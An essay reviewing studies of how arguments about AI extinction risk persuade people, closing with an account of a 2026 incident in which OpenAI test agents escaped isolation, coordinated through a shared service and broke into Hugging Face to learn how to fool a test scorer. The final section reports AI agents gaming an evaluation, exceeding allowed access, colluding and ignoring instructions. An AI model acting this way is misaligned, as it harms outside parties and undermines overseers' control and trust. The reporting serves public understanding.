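In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers, describes its tests of short written arguments. About 570 Americans took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again. Ten texts were arguments for AI risk. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

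The arguments had little effect. In the main poll 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. (The median was 11%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up.)

In an earlier AI Impacts poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people who answered, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and seven raised it, often after saying that they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. Support theory predicts this difference, because listing reasons why a catastrophe might not happen makes it seem less likely. Debates about AI risk usually include both sides, so a test that shows people only one side probably overstates the effect of a warning in public.

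The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control: people with bad aims using AI, very destructive tools, and change too fast to manage. Arguments about AI as a rival species or as a capable agent with the wrong goals came next. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use most in public, did worst, and did worse than the text about music.

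One reader of the results suggested that estimates fell because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on human extinction, and most participants had started higher. Someone who begins at 24% and then learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate. If this is right, participants were deferring to the experts, and a version that quoted 30% might have raised their estimates. Nobody seems to have tested this.

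The ranking itself is weak evidence. With five hundred people divided among eleven texts, each text had about 45 readers, of whom on average about nine raised their estimate and seven lowered it. If two or three people had answered differently, an argument could have moved several places. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and the control result fits that description, since the text about music was the third most compelling of the eleven.

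### Choosing the best and worst message

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

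They used a method called best-worst scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random. The participant picked the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. Every message therefore appeared about 3,500 times in total (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the times people picked it as worst from the times they picked it as best, and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score

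(1,200 − 700) / 3,500 ≈ +0.14

This method prevents people from giving every message top marks, as they often do with ratings. On average, messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

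The scores only compare the messages with each other. Suppose messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction would persuade 60%, 55%, 50% and 45% of people, respectively, to sign a petition. Extinction would rank last even though nearly half the public would sign. The ranking would be the same if the figures were 6%, 5.5%, 5% and 4.5%. The scores also don't measure whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs, because participants never estimated a risk before and after reading.

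Participants were also predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So although jobs scored highest as a theme for getting people to act, people may seldom take political action over them.

Trippenbach and colleagues say they want to mobilise the public. They plan to use worries about jobs and children to win audits, safety tests and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This gives them an interest in a result that favours those themes. But they also say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they were not looking for a reason to dismiss that risk.

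*From Catastrophic to Concrete* compared messages about extinction with messages about other subjects, although its title suggests a comparison of vague messages with specific ones. A detailed story about extinction might have done better than a vague one and still done worse than a message about jobs. The results also give a small reason for caution about using stories. For jobs and children, plain statements of risk did better than emotionally vivid stories. The message that did worst in the mental health group was a first-person account of an AI therapist that had made the speaker doubt what was real.

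### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Each explanation comes from well-known research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to AI is "inferential", meaning that they have no experiment that directly shows these mechanisms at work.

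The first explanation, that people turn away from reminders of their own death, fits the results poorly. If it were right, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too. In an experiment by a master's student at Oxford, described below, the most frightening article about AI also raised people's estimates of the risk more than the hopeful one did.

Some readers find *AI 2027* unbelievable, perhaps partly because its story depends on exponential growth, with AI improving itself faster and faster. Exponential growth is less useful for explaining how people respond to a one-line message, which has little room to describe it.

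The third explanation fits better, because jobs and children are part of most people's lives. Yet mental health is personal too, and it scored below weapons of mass destruction, which few people have met. (Without the message about the therapist, the mental health theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.)

A simpler explanation, which doesn't assume any bias, is that people think AI is less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm, as Hoes and Gilardi found. Someone who believes that will sensibly say that a message about jobs is more likely to make them act. If this explanation is right, campaigners would have to persuade people that extinction is plausible, and a more personal tone would not be enough.

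Search data gives some support to the view that people respond to stories about individuals. Global Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues call this evidence illustrative, because searches fluctuate with the news and are weak evidence of lasting interest.

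### Articles, videos and who published them

Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports how 500 American and Dutch participants responded to news stories warning about AI. Alexia Georgiadis ran the study for the Observatory in December 2022, using ten surveys of 50 people each. After participants read an article or watched a video, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

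The increase is about five times the one AI Impacts found, but the study had no control group. People gave an estimate, spent several minutes on a warning about extinction, and then answered the same question again, so many of them must have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

The Observatory's other main measure makes the articles and videos look even more effective. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction, before and after the article or video, and 40% of them added AI to their list or moved it up. Georgiadis counted any rise as an increase in awareness and treated a fall the same as no change. If an article had no effect, but 10% of participants moved AI up at random and another 10% moved it down, this method would still have given the article a 10% success rate.

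The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with seven newer items and 350 Americans. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that items from outlets participants trusted tended to do better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. The two Fox items did worst at getting people to list AI as a cause of extinction, but the Fox video raised the average probability participants gave by about eight points, as much as the Economist article did.

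Trust in the outlet also cannot explain the different results for two articles in Time. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate by 11 points, while one by Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about four. The articles differed in author, argument and length, and any of these could explain the gap. The gap could also be due to chance, because with only 50 readers, a single person who moves from 10% to 90% raises the average by 1.6 points.

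The open question about causes of extinction has proved more useful than the before-and-after comparisons because it does not mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory still uses it to track awareness, and counts answers such as "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology". The share of participants who named AI before being shown any material rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. This is an increase of 78%, which the Observatory misreports as 178%.

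### Fear and hope

For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, an Oxford student, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a version of an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version covered only the risks, another stressed promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

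The frightening article raised readers' perception of the risk the most. 9% of its readers rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. Johanna found that the frightening article was less credible and that readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work.

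A writer who wants readers to take the risk seriously might therefore choose a different tone from one who wants them to support a law. But the experiment used only one article for each tone, and the hopeful one contained information about solutions that the frightening one lacked, so readers may have responded to the information more than to the tone. Johanna also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asks people to treat the results with caution.

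### Newer tests

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to testing a vivid scenario. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings: an explanation of the problem by Stuart Russell, an older essay on several dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* with a vivid story set in the near future, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction.

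Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant difference between the readings. This does not show that they work equally well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, an experiment needs roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

where *d* is the size of the difference in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per group, so the survey could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. That is several times what a short text usually achieves.

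The written comments are more informative. When asked what was least plausible in what they had read, some experts named the assumption that past trends in computing would continue. Another expert complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A detailed scenario should draw objections to specific steps, as it did from the first group, but it also risks being dismissed as a dramatic story without evidence.

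In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) says that the July script supported its case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. The new script was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified.

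People also began naming films and television series, including *2001* and *Terminator*, partly because the August script mentioned science fiction. They still took the danger seriously, perhaps because they knew the event had happened. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, published no figures, and changed other parts of the script at the same time. Participants in the July groups had supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the better script may not have been needed to win support for them.

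Other recent results are harder to use. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of people said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk. The pilot relied on people's own reports of how much their views had changed, a weak method that Lord, Ross and Lepper also used in 1979. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), students gave AI risks an average rating of 3.70 when the survey simply named them and 2.98 when it put the same risks in a specific setting, such as job losses in manufacturing. This suggests that detail does not always make a danger seem greater. The lower rating may also be logical, because job losses in one industry are only part of job losses in general.

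### What the studies compared

Hardly any of these studies isolated the amount of detail.

| Study | What differed between the texts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Theme | People who saw no headlines |
| AI Impacts | Argument, including one that relied on a source (experts) | A text about AI and music |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme, and style within each theme | The other messages |
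| Existential Risk Observatory | Source, author, format and length together | The same people beforehand |
| Johanna | Tone, and information about solutions | A control group |
| Field | Author, argument and detail together | An article that did not mention extinction |
| Engagious | Source in July, a real event in August | The earlier script |

A search in October 2026 found no trial that randomly assigned members of the public to receive either a general warning or a detailed account of the same AI catastrophe. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

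The best recent evidence on the effect of detail comes from two experiments on subjects other than AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a distant event. They tested it in one trial with 1,007 Americans, about cuts to science funding, and another with 894, about a cyberattack on satellites. In each trial, some participants used the system to write about the event, while others read a ready-made story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

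Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer than reading the ready-made one did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Its effect on policy opinions was much less consistent, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. People who knew less about the subject generally changed their opinions more, as newcomers did in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares. If this applies to AI, a detailed scenario may have had more influence in 2022 than it would after four years of argument about extinction.

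Specific details both helped and hurt the stories. Every science-funding story included a 14-month wait to see a specialist. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked participants what had worked and what had not, the wait was the second most common answer to both questions. It helped some people picture the harm, but others rejected the number. Of the substantive complaints about the satellite story, 37% were about plausibility, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet the satellite story changed opinions more, so an audience can complain about a story and still be influenced by it.

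### How to test detail directly

A decisive experiment would compare two texts about the same catastrophe that differ only in how much they explain about how it happens. Both could say, for example, that an AI system escapes its developers' control and causes a pandemic that kills everyone. The general version would not explain how this happened, and would fill the remaining space with background on the company and statements of how serious the danger is. The detailed version would name the servers the system rents, the laboratory it deceives and the month of each step. Both should have the same author, length and closing sentence. A third group would read something unrelated, such as the text about music.

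A second detailed version could replace the laboratory with swarms of nanomachines. If familiar steps persuade people and strange ones do not, as the experiment on imagining diseases suggests, the two detailed versions should have different effects. Researchers should also write several catastrophe scenarios in each of these forms, because with only one text per group, one clumsy sentence could determine the result.

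Participants would have to state their party and prior opinion before reading anything. Afterwards, they would type in their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. A text box is better than a slider because AI Impacts found that people using a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, perhaps because they could not hit the same number twice. Some randomly chosen readers of the detailed version should instead estimate the chance that exactly the events it describes happen. If their average estimate is higher than the other readers' average for extinction by any route, they have committed the conjunction fallacy, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did with the flood in California.

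An experiment comparing a detailed scenario with a general version could measure salience and clarity as well as persuasion. To measure salience, researchers would ask participants to rank AI against problems such as war and the cost of living. To test whether detail clarifies the disagreement, they would ask participants what they doubt and what evidence would change their minds. Raters who did not know which text each participant had read would then judge how specific the answers were. Asking only which step participants doubt would be unfair to the general version, which gives them no steps to name. A second survey a month later would show which effects had lasted.

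The difference between two warnings is likely to be smaller than the difference between a warning and no warning. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group (16 / 0.1²), or 6,400 for the four groups. Testing for polarisation, meaning whether detail moves one party 0.1 standard deviations further than another, takes about four times as many people, or 6,400 per group. Researchers could save money on that test by comparing only the general version with one detailed version, which would take about 12,800 people, not many more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited in total.

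The Engagious result suggests adding one more text, a true account of an AI incident as detailed as the invented story. Engagious replaced a warning from famous people with a description of a real event, so its result can't show whether the August audience responded to the detail or to the event being real.

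## Experiments in which experts argued over the details

Participants in the message tests usually spent a few minutes on a short text. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants argued about threats to humanity for four months, from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events over the short term. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

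The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

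When the institute published the results in July 2023, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI before, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them while also considering a dozen other questions. He also thought some of the "AI experts" might be people who made robot arms. By then the institute had run a second study, designed partly to test such objections.

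### Eight weeks on one question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It ran through April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of these concerned participants.

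The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would probably not count, although it would be an existential risk in the usual sense.

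The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. One, who went from 60% to 30%, mentioned a public statement by leading figures and was apparently reassured by it. This was presumably the one-sentence warning about extinction, which came out the day before the project ended.

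### The search for questions that would change minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. They turned the best into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and a few that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the medians for four of the questions.

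| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Chance of existential catastrophe if it happens (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
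| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic explained that these researchers thought very differently, so if they were unconvincing now, a later change of mind might not mean much. Several commonly debated questions, such as whether AI would speed up American economic growth, made no difference to the median person on either side.

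The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, and the pair in the middle had the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR or a similar group reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
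| Estimate if one does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if none does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the answer is yes, Blake hardly moves, Yael becomes much more worried, and the gap grows. It shrinks only if the answer is no. Their two forecasts combine to about a 22% chance of a yes, so the gap they should expect afterwards is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues' own measure, which uses logarithms, puts the reduction at about 5%.

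Even that point depends on whose odds one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because anyone who expects new evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap narrows to 20.9 points, but only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does.

Blake was also harder to persuade than most sceptics. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of such a finding. A low estimate limits how much anyone can expect to learn, because someone at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% (10% of 1% is already 0.1%).

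Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one question could explain roughly 5 to 10% of the disagreement. They did not ask what people would think if several of the events happened together, so the questions might explain more as a set. The answers were also rough. For example, the concerned group's median, conditional on AI killing people in two incidents of growing size, rose to 37% in the ten-minute version of the question but fell to 17% in the longer version.

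### Sooner or later

The groups often disagreed about the near future. For example, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that the American government would require testing of AI systems before release was 80%, while the sceptics' was 10%. But learning the answers to most of these near-term questions would not have changed anyone's view of extinction risk much. The groups disagreed more about what happens after 2030.

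Both sides expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the concerned group putting the probability at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies and governments might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

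A participant suggested asking about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

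(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

This evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing, but it understates the gap between the groups because the set of outcomes mixes extinction with much milder harms. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive, the difficulty that RAND's researchers later stressed.

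Most research on forecasting skill covers events up to two years away, so nobody knows how reliable a forecast for the year 3000 is. Part of the disagreement may come from how people express uncertainty as a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. If people are asked how confident they are of rolling a star, they could answer 1/6, counting only the star they know about. If they are asked how possible a star is, they might answer 4/6, counting every side that may have one. Both answers fit the same evidence. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worried researcher who counts every danger not yet ruled out could differ in a similar way.

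### Understanding without agreement

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. They take this as moderate evidence against Alexander's explanation, and they are probably right, since the sceptics had also spent 80 hours on the subject.

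Two of the concerned participants' summaries include complaints that sceptics make publicly about scenarios. One lists the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying" among the sceptics' best arguments. The other lists the point that a story of how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for estimating its probability.

Sceptics also argued that human extinction by 2100 was unlikely because many things would have to go wrong. The concerned group replied that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Which argument is correct depends on what happens by default once AI is far more capable than people, and eight weeks of discussion did not settle that. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left the concerned group's reply out of their summaries, even though it was the first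 argument on that group's own list. This suggests the two sides understood each other less well than the report implies.

The project succeeded in showing why the two groups disagreed, even though their estimates barely moved. It found that the sceptics wanted demonstrations where the concerned group accepted theory, and that economic growth was a poor topic to argue about. It cannot show whether participants understood each other better than they had in March, because they took the survey only at the end.

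Scholars in other fields report much the same experience. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that no one's had, and 41% that it was complicated. One respondent in the last group had learned when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did, which is progress even if neither gave up a theory.

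Readers of the institute's summary also discussed why the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain, in several steps, why the future will be different, whereas a sceptic can just point to the past. Another thought this was probably true, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is unlikely to be an exception. That reply is fair, because having a good reason to make a long argument doesn't make the argument more reliable.

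Nobody in the project had to dispute a full scenario like *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is an open question how much the different scenarios people have in mind affect their forecasts.

### Tools and agents

The safety readings in Field's 2025 survey had only small and inconclusive effects on AI experts. The experts' answers to questions about their beliefs led Field to a different explanation of the disagreement, that many sceptics do not know the arguments.

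Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw it as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6 and industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.6.

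Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as gaining resources and not being switched off. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

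Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. It could equally be that worrying about AI leads people to read more about it. His explanation also doesn't easily account for the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, who had read the arguments and could summarise most of them, but whose estimates stayed at about 0.1%. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the few safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme where he did the work.

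The survey also shows that people who agree with a broad statement can still disagree with each other about the risks it refers to. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% said those risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100 = 20).

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters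 underestimated progress more than experts did. Superforecasters had expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These misses are a good reason to trust the superforecasters' AI timelines less, but a weaker reason to raise the sceptics' estimates of extinction. In 2023 the median sceptic said that rapid progress in AI coding would leave their estimate at 0.12%, and that AI solving new mathematical problems would hardly change it. But one sceptic said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because they expected dangerous AI to take a long time to arrive. Anyone who reasons that way should expect some of that later risk sooner if AI is arriving decades early.

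The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, which it asked about written scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that panellists had to pick one of the three scenarios and could not answer "none of these". Readers also objected to how the institute reported the results, and it then changed its wording, according to comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, which is not the same as giving that scenario a 23% chance. An expert could expect a quarter of their colleagues to choose it and still be sure that most of its events would not happen.

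Nobody seems to have followed up with the original 22 participants to ask whether the events of 2026 changed their minds. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. A yes requires evaluators to conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test, so the break-in at Hugging Face does not settle it. But the break-in was a real event, and the sceptics had said in 2023 that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory.

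## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Until then, the debate about losing control of AI had relied mostly on stories and laboratory tests.

### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's own models

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the system used. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no safeguards. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred only to "the attacker".

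Most readers probably pictured a criminal with a powerful new tool. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. In the comments, two readers likened it to the plot of a *Terminator* film.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. A developer had lost control of its own system, although the break-in had looked like misuse by a criminal. The damage was the same either way, so Hugging Face could not have told which had happened from the damage alone.

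OpenAI's first explanation was that the models had been looking for the test's answers. A week later, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". Two reports on 26 August cast doubt on both accounts. One was OpenAI's own technical report, which the company summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other was by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and why.

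### What the investigators found

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

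Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read the research paper about the test, and believed that an automatic scorer would fail them for getting the string in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the agents got the strings, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

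"Motive" here means the reasons agents wrote out before acting. OpenAI called the search for solutions a primary driver of the incident and gave it more weight than the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer, which it also described.

Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

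If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. Most agents never found the message board, but of the 533 active on it during the attack, more than 90% joined in.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation and spent six days at its offices, where they received about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They also could not question the main model involved. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that it made errors and might have given them a misleading picture.

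### Rival descriptions

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, said OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems "entirely of their own accord", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. No person chose Hugging Face as a target or approved the attack, and some agents carried on after writing that what they were doing was probably unauthorised.

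However, Coxon's phrase leaves out how much OpenAI's set-up contributed. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task, often an impossible one, and let many of them run for days. It had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings. One agent at first held back because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

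A journalist named Aisha gave nearly the opposite description while answering readers' questions. She said that the agents were following instructions to pass a test, and warned that attributing intentions to AI helps companies lobby for favourable regulation. The Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reposted the exchange, which probably first appeared in the Guardian.

She was right that the agents' aim was narrow. But their instructions were to use one particular flaw, with a warning that any other method would fail, so they were disobeying the instructions in order to get the score. Some agents also refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". These refusals would be hard to explain if the agents had simply been following orders, and they also count against Fortune's statement that the AI did not know it was hacking.

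In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety.

An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff repaired it, unaware of how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signs, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also focused on the company's response.

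OpenAI had not applied its system for monitoring agents' reasoning to these tests. It says the system it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because by August OpenAI knew what to look for.

Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked anyone. OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but its later *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The motive matters less to people who defend computer networks. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended familiar precautions, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code, and described only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

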